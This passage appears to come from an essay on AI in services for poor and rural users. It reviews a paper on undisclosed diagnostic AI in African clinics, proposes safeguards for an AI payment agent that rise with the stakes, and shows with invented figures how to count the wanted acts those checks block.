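A patient can't object to an AI system if she doesn't know about it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, an August 2026 paper on diagnostic AI, argues that patients in Tanzania, Zambia and Ghana are already in this position.

The paper documents the AI systems better than what patients know about them. In Tanzania, software screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis and can work without a trained reader on site. Researchers in Zambia have tested AI for detecting tuberculosis and diabetic eye disease. In Ghana, phone chatbots collect symptoms and recommend what to do. The paper also reviews the countries' AI strategies and finds no enforceable duty to tell patients about the AI.

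The paper infers from this that patients are not told. It states this as fact about tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, but reports no interviews with patients there. It is more careful about Zambia, noting that the accuracy studies mostly don't address whether patients were informed. That omission is weak evidence, because a nurse might have explained the system without any researcher recording it. The paper's claim is plausible but untested. The paper itself says that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region understand these systems, and it calls its own proposals hypotheses.

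Under one proposal, a patient or clinician could always have a human review the result before anyone acts on it. That review could be slow where clinicians are scarce, and the shortage is often why a clinic uses the software. But telling the patient that a computer read her X-ray takes one sentence, so the shortage doesn't justify leaving it out.

### Safeguards that rise with the stakes

The obvious compromise is to check lightly when a mistake would be minor and easy to undo, and more carefully when it would be serious or permanent. Some services already do something like this. PROMPTS lets AI answer non-medical questions but sends medical ones to human staff. Its staff also reviewed Hausa answers at a stage when the more mature Swahili model could reply directly, so the level of checking depended on the model's reliability as well as the stakes.

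For Meena, the arrangement might look like this.

| What the agent is about to do | Safeguard | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay her usual bill within a limit she set | A spoken report from the bank | A person helps her before the due date |
| Pay someone new | Read-back and a question about undoing the payment | The bank holds the money while a person rings her |
| Share her health details | Spoken question pairs and the offer of a witness | The programme keeps her place while a person rings her |
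| Transfer most of her savings | Open questions, an independent person and a day's delay | The money stays where it is |

The last column matters as much as the safeguards. In the first three rows, a failed check gets Meena more help instead of ending the service, but this works only if the help arrives in time. Dennison and colleagues studied ASHABot, a service for Indian health workers. It sent questions the AI couldn't answer to local experts, who often replied too late, and some patients left without guidance.

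The weak point of the compromise is that someone has to decide which acts are serious. A payment of 500 rupees is 2.5% of a 20,000-rupee balance but 71% of a 700-rupee balance, and the customer with 700 rupees may need that money for a week's food. A threshold based on a share of the customer's balance would be fairer than a fixed sum, but the agent would have to see the balance, which may be unusually high just after wages arrive. Either threshold could miss a series of small payments that add up to a large one, and neither covers serious acts that involve no payment, such as revealing a pregnancy.

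Companies profit from completed payments, so a regulator or consumer organisation could set the minimum safeguards instead. Meena could ask for more, since she knows better than they do what losing 500 rupees would mean that week.

Software can also misclassify how much is at stake in a request. The PROMPTS team had people label about 100,000 messages to train a classifier that recognises urgent questions, because ready-made classifiers consistently failed on messages that mixed languages. If an agent can't classify a request, it should use the stronger safeguard, but then people who speak poorly supported languages will face the most checks.

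### Counting the people a check turns away

A company can easily count the payments its check stopped, but that number includes both mistakes it prevented and payments people wanted to make. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people call, and for 40 of them the agent is about to do something they don't want.

| Outcome | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it and got it | 960 | 900 |
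| Wanted it but the check stopped it | 0 | 60 |
| Didn't want it but it happened | 40 | 16 |
| Didn't want it and the check stopped it | 0 | 24 |

The check prevents 24 unwanted acts and blocks 60 wanted ones. Even before counting everyone's time, it is worthwhile only if an unwanted act is at least 2.5 times as bad as blocking a wanted one. If a person then helps users complete 45 of the 60 blocked acts, only 15 remain blocked, and the check looks much better. The service should therefore record what happens in the weeks after the call, as well as how the call ended.

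Complaints alone can't supply these figures. Their number might fall because the agent makes fewer mistakes, or because the people who would have complained hung up during the check. Some users will also blame themselves instead of complaining. An independent interviewer should contact a random sample of everyone who started a call, including those who refused, failed the check or hung up, and ask what they wanted and what they got. The records should show whether the caller or the agent refused.

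Interviewers should also ask about schooling, language and where the caller lives, but should not pass these details to the agent. If rural women fail the check twice as often as urban women but understand the act equally well when the interviewer talks it through with them, the check is probably measuring familiarity with tests. Any randomised trial of the checks should count missed bills and abandoned calls as well as unwanted payments.
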